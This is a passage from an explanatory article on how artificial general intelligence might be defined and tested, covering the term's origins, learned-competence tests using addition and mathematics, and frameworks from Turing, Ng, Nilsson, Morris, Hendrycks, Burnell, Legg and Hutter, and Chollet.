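# Operational criteria for artificial general intelligence and tests based on learned competence in a domain

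## What a test of learned competence is meant to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad, human-like ability across many kinds of task. Researchers do not agree on the exact criterion, so a company that announces AGI and a critic who denies it may both be right by their own definitions. One long-standing proposal for checking such claims is a learned-competence test, which assesses whether a system can learn to master a demanding domain, very often mathematics, without parts that its designers wrote for that domain. A pocket calculator fails such a test however well it multiplies, because engineers built multiplication into it.

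### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology about the danger of new arms races. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace a person in almost any industrial or military job, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, and his argument did not depend on how they acquired their abilities.

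The term spread independently of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title was too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

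The new term "artificial general intelligence" suited researchers who felt that their field had narrowed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it was a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, objects that the label divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and everyone else, although the "narrow" work on games later helped the whole field.

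*Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) describes systems that have some self-understanding and self-control, can solve complex problems in many contexts, and can learn to solve "new problems that they didn't know about at the time of ...". The learned-competence test is based on the last of these abilities, because builders cannot have written into the machine the solution to a problem they did not have in mind.

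Goertzel and Pennachin distinguished work on AGI from purely theoretical research and from "narrow AI", meaning programs for a single task such as playing chess or diagnosing diseases. They reviewed earlier attempts at general intelligence, including Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in the mid-1980s. Cyc employed a large group of trained staff to type in common-sense knowledge as logical formulas. A concept that people encode in this way, as symbols, rules or features, is a hand-built representation. Goertzel and Pennachin allowed that Cyc's knowledge might one day be useful to a mature AGI, but thought it covered very little of what a mind needs.

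### What makes a criterion operational

A description like the one in the 2007 book does not give judges a procedure to follow. An operational criterion is a definition stated as a procedure and a threshold, so that different judges can apply it and reach the same result. Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation, was an early attempt at one.

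The word "operational" comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures. He had to work out what a pressure reading meant there. In 1927 he concluded that a concept needs a method of measurement, and that two methods strictly give two concepts. Measuring a table with a ruler and measuring the distance to the moon by timing a light beam are different operations. We can call both results "length" because the methods agree wherever both apply.

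Philosophers now regard operationalism as an extreme position when it is offered as a theory of what words mean. People judging AGI claims can still use its warning without accepting that theory. Two tests labelled "AGI" may measure different things, and nobody has shown that they agree where they overlap.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, requires a definition to include a possible failure condition, since "a definition that cannot be failed cannot be passed", and to state a standard of comparison. Its authors must also fix the threshold before they see the results. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) also asks that a definition be falsifiable, but Aguilera Briones is more careful on this point. No experiment can refute a definition, because it is not a hypothesis, but a system can fail to meet the definition when a judge applies it.

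The phrase "human-level" meets these demands poorly. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no standard set of tasks, agreed way to combine the scores, or fixed budget of time or resources. In 2007, Goertzel and Pennachin preferred "general" to "human-level" partly because of a similar worry.

### Three ways to make a machine add

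Addition is a simple enough skill to show how an operational criterion can miss what a judge wants to know. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. A script tests each entry on 10,000 random pairs generated from a fixed seed, and the entry passes if it gets at least 99% of the sums right. Anyone can run the script and reach the same verdict, but the score doesn't show how the machine came to be able to add.

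A machine that adds correctly might use a stored table. The IBM 1620, a computer of the 1960s, had no adding circuit. According to its manual (IBM, 1965), it looked up sums in an "Add table" at a set place in memory, where a mark on a digit signalled a carry. In Columbia University Computing History's *The IBM 1620 Data Processing System*, a former student recalls a popular prank of loading false values into the tables so that a friend's program produced garbage. But the table covered only the hundred pairs of single digits. The 1620 could add longer numbers because engineers had also built in a routine for working through the digits and passing on the carry.

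Without such a routine, a table is useless on anything it does not contain. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this with addition modulo 113, in which only the remainder after division by 113 counts. Of the 12,769 possible pairs, the experimenters stored the answers to 3,830 in a table and tested it on the other 8,939, where it could do no better than chance, about 0.9%. They then averaged the table's outputs over all the pairs that share a sum, and accuracy rose to 100%. The table had not changed, but grouping pairs by their sum requires knowing how to add, so the averaging step had supplied the addition.

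A machine can also add because somebody wrote down the algorithm. In the schoolbook method, you work from right to left, adding the two digits in each column and any carry, then writing the last digit of the result and carrying the rest. For 47 + 38, you add 7 and 8 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. A few lines of code can do this for numbers of any length. Such code is a built-in module, a component that designers wrote for one domain.

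The remaining way is to train a network on examples. The network starts with more or less arbitrary values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A training program runs it on sums with known answers and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to reduce the error. By April 2026 the smallest trained network on AdderBoard had 62 parameters and made no mistakes on the test. Zarechnev (2026) reduced the number to 57 in *57 Parameters Is All You Need*.

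AdderBoard has another category, in which people work out the parameters by analysis and set them by hand. The smallest of these adders has 10 parameters and also scores 100%. It gives the same answers as the trained transformer, even though a person chose its algorithm and training produced whatever the other one uses. A judge cannot tell the two apart from any number of addition problems, and needs the record of how the parameters got their values.

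Training can create structure inside a system. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* examined a one-layer network that had learned to add and found that it processes each digit in a separate, parallel stream, with different procedures for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. Each stream is a learned representation, meaning a pattern inside the system that training produced and that functions as a concept, in this case something like "the hundreds column".

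A test score can suggest that a system has learned much more than it has. The network in *Too Big to Think* (2025) learned from single-digit problems and correctly solved ones it had never seen, such as 5 + 7. On problems with inputs up to 19, it scored 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction. It had learned something beyond its examples, but it had hardly learned addition in the usual sense.

Every network starts with priors, which are anything a system has before it learns, including its architecture, rules and starting knowledge. AdderBoard lets contestants choose the architecture and write the digits in reverse order, which suits a method that works from right to left. They may also choose the order of the training examples, and one successful entry used a schedule with extra carrying problems. That schedule is part of the network's experience, not a prior, but its designer plainly knew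 what is hard about addition.

Papailiopoulos uses a substitution test to separate what the model does from what the code running it does. The code must be generic enough to work for a different task if someone swaps in different parameters. If the code lines up the digits or keeps track of the carry, then "the Python code is solving the problem, not the model".

### How language models learn, and what surrounds them

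Current AGI claims centre on large language models. The same distinctions apply to these models but are far harder to draw. To train one, developers split an enormous collection of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and repeats the process with another stretch.

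George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) reports an argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that predicting text well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. For example, a network that can add will predict what follows "47 + 38 =". But a network that was trained on the same line will also predict it, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that the network can add.

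Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. In mathematics the grader may just be a program that compares the final number with a known answer. Nobody has to spell out the steps, so the model can learn a method that no person gave it. People still decide what the model practises by choosing the problems and the grader.

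A trained language model turns text into more text. To use it for tasks, developers put it inside a harness, the software that passes it inputs, keeps its notes and lets it use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. If a task requires a long multiplication, the model can write a line of Python, which the harness runs before returning the product as text. The model learned to use Python through training, but a built-in module did the multiplication.

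People draw opposite conclusions from a model's use of tools. A speaker at the World Science Festival argued that most recent progress has come from things like the harness, and that the harness, with its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters, is old-fashioned symbolic AI. Agüera y Arcas, in Musser's account, treats the ability to call on other modules as another way language opens up new capacities. Both can be right, because they are crediting different things. The tools count in favour of a claim about what a model and its tools can do together, but to judge whether the model learned mathematics, we have to know what it can do with the tools switched off.

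An especially important tool in mathematics is the proof checker, a program such as Lean that verifies that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. A judge therefore need not trust the proof's author, but somebody must still confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Running the checker on a finished proof does not reduce the credit due to the system that found it, but a system that can run the checker as it works and discard whatever fails has had the help of a built-in module.

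### From one domain to others

When a system passes a learned-competence test, it has become good at something hard even though its designers wrote nothing specific to that domain. The skill therefore came from more general machinery for learning, which may be able to acquire other skills given different experience. A pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic, but this doesn't support the same inference because its designers built the arithmetic in.

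The 62-parameter adder learned to add through a generic training algorithm and has no capacity left for other skills. Its success is evidence about the training method, which can produce other networks for other tasks. To call a particular system generally intelligent, a judge needs evidence that the system itself can learn more skills.

The choice of domain also matters. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser notes that some people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models, unlike people, have no clean division between language and reasoning. A test based on mathematics would need its own argument that mastering the domain brings broader capacity. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks that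 a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the entire internet first, so on his view the amount of experience a system needs matters too.

On September 3, 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent. Before accepting a claim like that on the strength of what a system has learned, a judge has to answer these questions:

1. Which criterion of general intelligence is at stake: a list of things the system must be able to do, or a measure of how well it learns, such as François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills?
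2. What did people build into the system and its harness, and what did training produce?
3. How well does the system do on problems that it has not met before?
4. Could it have found its results without having read them, or something close to them, somewhere in its training data?
5. What has it learned inside: a method that works across the domain, or a patchwork that happens to cover the test?
6. Does competence in this one domain give good reason to expect competence in others?

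## Criteria that list what a system must be able to do

Most proposed criteria for AGI concern performance. They list what a system must be able to do, and the best of them also specify how well. A judge then looks only at the results. François Chollet's measure of learning efficiency is the best-known exception. Performance is a sensible place to start because it is easier to observe than learning. But most of these criteria can't be used to tell whether a system learned mathematics, because a system that learned it would get the same mark as one whose engineers built it in.

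### Passing for a person

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game because he did not want to define thinking. He pointed out that if ordinary usage settled what "machine" and "think" mean, an opinion poll could answer the question "Can machines think?" He found this absurd and replaced the question with another.

Anyone who runs the game has to choose the rules, such as how long the conversation lasts and how many judges the machine must fool. From 1990 Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that could win. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), the winner would probably have had to fool half the judges in a 30-minute conversation that also involved sound and images. Such rules made the game operational, but it still measured the wrong thing. Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General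 Intelligence*, recalls that programs in the Loebner contest needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, and that this perhaps mattered more than intelligence. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in the Google DeepMind paper *Position*, add that modern language models already pass some versions of the game, which makes it a poor marker of AGI.

Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed a replacement, the Turing-AGI Test, in January 2026. The test subject is either an AI system or a skilled professional, and gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and software such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that the subject can do on that computer. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, then have the subject take calls, and give feedback throughout. The AI system passes if it does the work as well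 as a skilled human.

Ng kept the part of Turing's game that he thinks worked, the judge's freedom to ask for anything. When a test's questions are fixed in advance, developers end up tuning their models to them, at least indirectly. A judge prevents this by revealing nothing beforehand. But two judges may set different jobs and reach different verdicts on the same system. Ng also does not specify how many jobs a system must do, or how to decide whether it did one "as well as" a person. A system that was excellent at call-centre work and bad at everything else would pass if the judge happened to pick that job. A pass is therefore weak evidence of generality unless many judges have tested the system on many jobs.

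### Doing the work that people are paid for

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, suggested in 2005 replacing Turing's game with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces a passage in which Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. He had real job listings in mind, and his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so he did not limit the test to desk work.

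Nilsson then relaxed the condition so that machines need only be capable of doing the jobs, whether or not employers actually automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI suggested testing this with an agreed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. No single human could pass all of those exams, but MIRI replies that an unusually able person might pass nearly any of them after a lifetime of training in each, and that a machine with general intelligence could train much faster.

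Nilsson's employment test does not measure how a machine acquired its skills, although Nilsson had a view on how it should. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him arguing against special-purpose systems and in favour of "educable" ones that start with minimal built-in abilities and learn the rest. But if engineers wrote a separate program for each job on the test's list and combined them into one system, that system would pass in full even though its makers had ignored his advice. MIRI describes a similar system, a "Kludge AI" that bundles the best narrow programs together, and denies that it has general intelligence because it could not necessarily apply what it learns in one domain to another.

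The most commercially influential definition, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, also belongs in this category. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" may matter, because several separate programs might together meet the definition. Aguilera Briones, who groups the charter with other economic definitions, takes such definitions to cover a collection of systems as well as a single one.

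Morris and colleagues like that the charter doesn't specify a mechanism, and they think economic value could serve as a measure. But they object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear market value. They also object that a system must be in use before it produces economic value, so a law that kept a capable machine out of hospitals would lower its rated intelligence.

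Researchers can at least measure parts of this. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI output from workers in the relevant jobs, covering over 3,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's classification. They chose tasks that involve text because a language model can attempt those. To judge whether a system meets the charter's criterion, someone would still have to add the remaining work, decide how much each task is worth and define "most".

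A cruder economic threshold would be much easier to check. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has.

### Depth and breadth

Researchers have often treated one impressive task as the sign of general intelligence and later regretted it. MIRI quotes a 1958 paper by Allen Newell and colleagues, who thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. They also recognised that a machine might succeed through some extremely effective trick that was as unlike human thinking as the wheel is unlike the leg. Deep Blue later beat the world chess champion, but Adams and colleagues note that it could not apply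 its skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, would have needed similar reprogramming to work in insurance or call-centre support.

A criterion can guard against such tricks by requiring many abilities at once. Morris and colleagues do this in their Levels of AGI framework, a grid that separates performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (the range of tasks it does that well).

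| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not rated | calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU and other rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
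| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The examples date from September 2023, so the column of general systems does not show where today's models rank. To earn a level in that column, a system must reach the stated performance on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. It may do better on some of them. The models of 2023 were "Competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at mathematics and most other tasks, so they were "Emerging" overall. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is the level closest to what most people have meant by AGI.

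The percentiles exclude people who lack the relevant skill. A system's English essays are compared only with those of adults who are literate and fluent in English, so the standard is higher than "better than the average person".

The grid is more a vocabulary for judges than a test, since Morris and colleagues deliberately propose no set of tasks. They call instead for a "living benchmark" that people keep adding tasks to. The general column is also very coarse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that the grid makes every system either narrow or general, with nothing in between. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out several levels of generality instead. An extra column or two would help with a system that has mastered mathematics and programming but little else, since neither "narrow" nor "general"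 describes it well.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues list the abilities a system must have to count as AGI, which Morris and colleagues leave open. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at them. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and then into many narrower ones. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of statistical work on human ability tests, and it underlies most major intelligence tests today.

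Hendrycks and colleagues assign 10 points to each of ten broad abilities and count a total of 100 as AGI. Each ability's points are divided among narrower abilities, so mathematics, for example, has 2 points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
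| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile is uneven, with very high ability in some areas and surprising weakness in others. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, so it could not, for instance, recall the previous day's conversation. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, so the totals cannot be used to settle a claim about a newer model.

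Mathematics can add at most 10 points to the score, which limits how far it can support such a claim. GPT-5 earned 47 points on the other nine abilities, so its total would be 47 with no mathematics and 57 with perfect mathematics. The gain is the same whether the model learned the subject from textbooks and practice or engineers connected a program that solves the test problems by rules they wrote themselves. A model that can prove new theorems gets no extra points, because the mathematics part ends at calculus and has no points for research. A machine that did mathematics perfectly and nothing else would score 10, or 11 if it also earned the point for quick arithmetic under "speed".

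Learning mathematics might well bring other abilities with it, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that advanced problems require on-the-spot reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge. But under their scoring, a system gets reasoning points only for reasoning tasks, not for proofs.

### Comparing systems with a sample of people

The 2025 score has a well-educated adult as its standard, but no group of adults sat the whole test. Google DeepMind's second framework makes such a group part of the procedure. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten faculties, of which eight are basic:

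- perception, or taking in information from the environment
- generation, or producing speech, text, movements and actions on a computer
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.

Problem solving and social cognition complete the list, and each draws on several of the basic eight.

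Evaluation has three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks aimed at each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and developers should not have seen them. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Second, a large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Third, testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed in each faculty and the uncertainty of that figure. The uncertainty can be large, since a model may give very different answers when asked the same question twice.

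The result is a profile with ten entries, one for each faculty, and no total score. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on even one faculty is likely to struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on each, though the researchers would want further scrutiny even then. They offer a careful procedure but do not say which of these profiles is AGI, so judges must still agree on the threshold.

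Mathematics also has a small role in this profile. Knowledge of science and mathematics is one part of memory, and solving problems in a particular domain is one part of problem solving. A system that excelled at mathematics but could not plan or read a social situation would still have obvious gaps.

### Weights, people and pass marks

A single score depends on how its designers combine the parts. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and admit that other weights could be reasonable. If mathematics counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score about 67 and GPT-4 about 30. If the total were the lowest of the ten scores, both models would score 0, because neither could store long-term memories.

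*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes something close to this last rule. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and a system's score in each family is its worst result there. To reach a level, the system must clear a threshold in every family, so excellent mathematics cannot make up for missing memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their own total can hide such a gap, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile.

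Yet the weights don't affect the verdict that Hendrycks and colleagues care about most, which is whether a system is AGI. A system reaches 100 only with full marks on every ability, whatever the weights, as long as every weight is above zero. The claim that GPT-5 was "57% of the way to AGI" therefore depends on the equal weights, but any one of its gaps is enough to conclude that it was not AGI.

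The pass mark is harder to defend. Few people would get full marks on all ten abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a college degree implies. The profiles of Burnell and colleagues have a similar problem. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would beat the median on all of them (one half to the tenth power). Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be larger, but probably well under half. A machine that is "above the median across the board" is thus more evenly capable than most people in the sample.

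Morris and colleagues expect the right pass rate to be very high but below 100%, because individual people have uneven abilities too, and we still call them generally intelligent. They also say that judges can deny a system a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot. Taken strictly, this would require a 100% pass rate on typical tasks. They leave the exact figure as an open research question, so two judges using the grid can disagree about a system with a few odd failures.

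The three frameworks also differ in which humans they compare a system with. One uses adults who have the relevant skill, another a well-educated adult, and the third a sample of people who finished secondary school. This choice can change how the same ability ranks. A system that can just about pass a first course in calculus would beat most adults, many of whom never studied calculus or have forgotten it, but it might be near the bottom among people who use calculus at work.

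In work for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a deeper objection to borrowing human tests, arguing that their designers assume that everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A child who can explain the plot of a long film can almost certainly also remember what happened at breakfast, so nobody needs to check this in a child, but somebody does in a machine. Aguilera Briones makes the related point that a century of experience shows how to give these tests consistently to people but leaves open whether an item measures the same thing in a machine. Testing many abilities separately, as both ten-part frameworks do, reduces this problem because it assumes less about which abilities go together, but each item could still have a shortcut that no human would use.

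### What makes a criterion usable

Aguilera Briones offers a way to compare definitions as tools for reaching a public verdict, whatever their merits as accounts of intelligence. Each definition gets a mark of high, partial or low on five points:

1. Can competent people turn it into a test and agree on the outcome?
2. Does it require breadth, over a set of domains that nobody can change after seeing the results?
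3. Does it say whether the system must set its own goals, or whether answering prompts is enough?
4. Does it specify the standard of comparison, such as which humans and at what?
5. Does the same rule give comparable results over time?

The psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues gets high marks for testability, breadth and its standard of comparison. Levels of AGI gets high marks for breadth and for its explicit treatment of autonomy, and partial marks for the rest. OpenAI's charter gets partial marks on all five. Among other things, it does not specify how much human supervision a system may have or how long the system may take.

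Aguilera Briones's high mark for the testability of the ten-part score seems generous. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, let people grade them by hand, and expect different graders to publish their own estimates. That is a sensible way to keep up with new systems, but it is not a fully operational criterion. Aguilera Briones also did all the scoring alone, and says that independent judges still have to try the method.

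The same paper includes a worked example that is more persuasive than the marks. Aguilera Briones uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can succeed if the test is "many tasks" and those tasks are broad enough. It fails under the psychometric definition, because a well-educated adult also has a working long-term memory. Both sides can use "well-educated adult" in good faith, but they disagree about whether a system must match that adult at many things or at everything on a list.

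Aguilera Briones adds an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check it from outside and who may change it. OpenAI wrote its charter and can revise it. In 2026 it issued new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as giving AGI less prominence than the charter did. OpenAI promises in *Our principles* to be open about changes to its operating principles. Google DeepMind, which also builds the systems to be judged, produced both Levels of AGI and the cognitive framework. This is a reason to want the independent audit that Burnell and colleagues ask for, though it does not make a definition wrong.

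A definition could score highly on all five of these points and still ignore how a system acquired its abilities. A judge who cares about learning has to require it separately.

### Whether the origin of an ability counts

The first principle Morris and colleagues propose is "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". They argue that a definition should concern what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it came to do so. A machine need not think like a human or be conscious to qualify, and scientists have no agreed way to check for consciousness. The principle is also practical because judges can apply it without seeing a company's code or training records. In a footnote, they say that better methods of looking inside networks may one day make it possible to measure processes as well.

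Their own grid does not fully follow the principle. A calculator multiplies faster and more reliably than any human, so on performance alone it belongs at level 5 in the narrow column, next to the chess program Stockfish, but it is listed at level 0, "No AI". Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service through which people do small online jobs, is also at level 0, although it can handle a very wide range of tasks. These placements are reasonable, but they require knowing that engineers wrote the calculator's arithmetic and that humans do the work on Mechanical Turk. Deep Blue is at level 4 even though its engineers built in a great deal of chess knowledge. So some placements depend on where a system's ability comes from, and there is no rule for when that should count.

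Hendrycks and colleagues examine how a system gets its results for a different reason, which is that it may be using a strength to cover a missing ability. They call such workarounds "capability contortions." For example, language models lack long-term memory, so developers put a very large amount of material into the context window (the text a model can take in at once) each time. This is expensive, and it fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. Developers also connect models to search tools because the models recall facts unreliably, but search doesn't give a model lasting memory of its own experiences.

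By the same reasoning, a model that calls a calculator because it cannot multiply has a hidden gap in its arithmetic. But the objection is to substitutes that fail on demanding tasks, not to engineered parts in general. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might itself be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters in response to experience. If engineers added a module that fully provided an ability, the system would deserve the points for it.

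Burnell and colleagues go further and recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools and modules, because companies often do not disclose how their systems work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and the human brain has specialised parts too. They acknowledge the odd implication that a model becomes more intelligent when someone writes a better harness for it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than how well it remembers.

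One remedy is to give the people in the comparison the same tools as the system, which Burnell and colleagues treat as the minimum. José Hernández-Orallo, also writing for the OECD, argues that people should have their usual tools in such tests anyway, just as many mathematics exams allow calculators. This makes the comparison fairer but does not show where the system's own skill came from. Taking the tools away from both sides does not show this either, because a module inside the system may still be doing the mathematics.

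Several of these criteria do require learning as one ability among others. Levels of AGI includes it among the tasks a general system must perform, and Burnell and colleagues list it as one of their ten faculties. A system could pass the learning part by learning a new card game while relying on hand-written code for all its algebra. Learning and mathematics are marked separately, and neither mark depends on whether the system learned its mathematics.

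Ng's test comes closest to detecting built-in skill without inspecting the machine. The judge chooses the job in secret, so engineers cannot know which job to write a module for, and the training period gives the system a chance to learn it. Engineers could still write modules for the most common jobs in case the judge picks one. Such preparation helps less when the job is unusual, so a pass then depends more on what the system can learn during the test.

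## Criteria that ask how well a system learns

The judge in Andrew Ng's test picks a job in secret so that engineers cannot write a module for it in advance. Other researchers base their whole criterion on this idea. They give a system little credit for the skills it already has and a great deal for how well it learns new ones, although learning is much harder to measure than skill.

### Reward in every possible environment

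Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", later developed a mathematical definition of intelligence with Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wanted one measure for people, dogs, robots and chatbots. They rejected an IQ-style score because IQ only ranks someone within a group, and the machines in the group would keep changing. Research on animals gave them a better model. An experimenter cannot tell a rat what the task is, so the rat has to work it out from getting food when it does the right thing.

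Their measure places an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate and adds up how well it does:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from what has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Σ means that we add up the results for all environments.
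- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that can simulate it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits longer than another's therefore counts about a thousandth as much. This weighting builds in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter see the same principle in Raven's progressive matrices, a well-known human intelligence test where the simplest pattern that fits a row of shapes gives the right continuation.

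Nobody can calculate the score, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can work out K for all of them. Confirming that a program is the shortest for an environment would require ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. K also depends on the programming language. A practical test would have to use a sample of environments and a cruder measure of complexity.

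The formula contains no term for what designers built in, so an agent with a hand-written strategy for one maze gets the same credit in that maze as an agent that learned its way around. The only safeguard against this is the number of environments, since designers cannot write a strategy for each. This works for judging general intelligence, but it does not help determine whether a system learned a particular domain such as mathematics.

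### Skill for a given amount of practice

François Chollet, an AI researcher, put the missing term into his definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that high skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can always get more skill by adding built-in knowledge or training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, its efficiency on one task is:

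skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the useful information the system has at the start, and experience is the useful information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the system must work out for itself because neither its priors nor the training examples contain it. Averaging over all the tasks in the chosen range gives the system's intelligence for that range.

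Suppose two systems learn the same new card game, and both end up winning 80% of their games against the same opponent. They would score equally on a performance test, even if the first system needed 100 practice games and the second needed 1,000. If neither knew anything useful beforehand and every game offered the same amount of information, the first learned ten times as efficiently.

Suppose the first system's designers had built in strategy advice worth 900 games of practice. Its priors and experience would then also add up to 1,000. Its generalisation difficulty would be lower, because the advice covered much of what it would otherwise have had to work out, so it would rank below the second system. A judge who counted only practice games would get the order wrong. If the designers had built in a complete strategy, the system would have nothing left to generalise and would score zero,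 as a calculator does for arithmetic.

Chollet defines all these quantities as amounts of information, measured by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute them exactly either. A test designer can instead control them by choosing tasks that need only priors everybody has, allowing very little practice, and making every task new.

### Puzzles that nobody can prepare for

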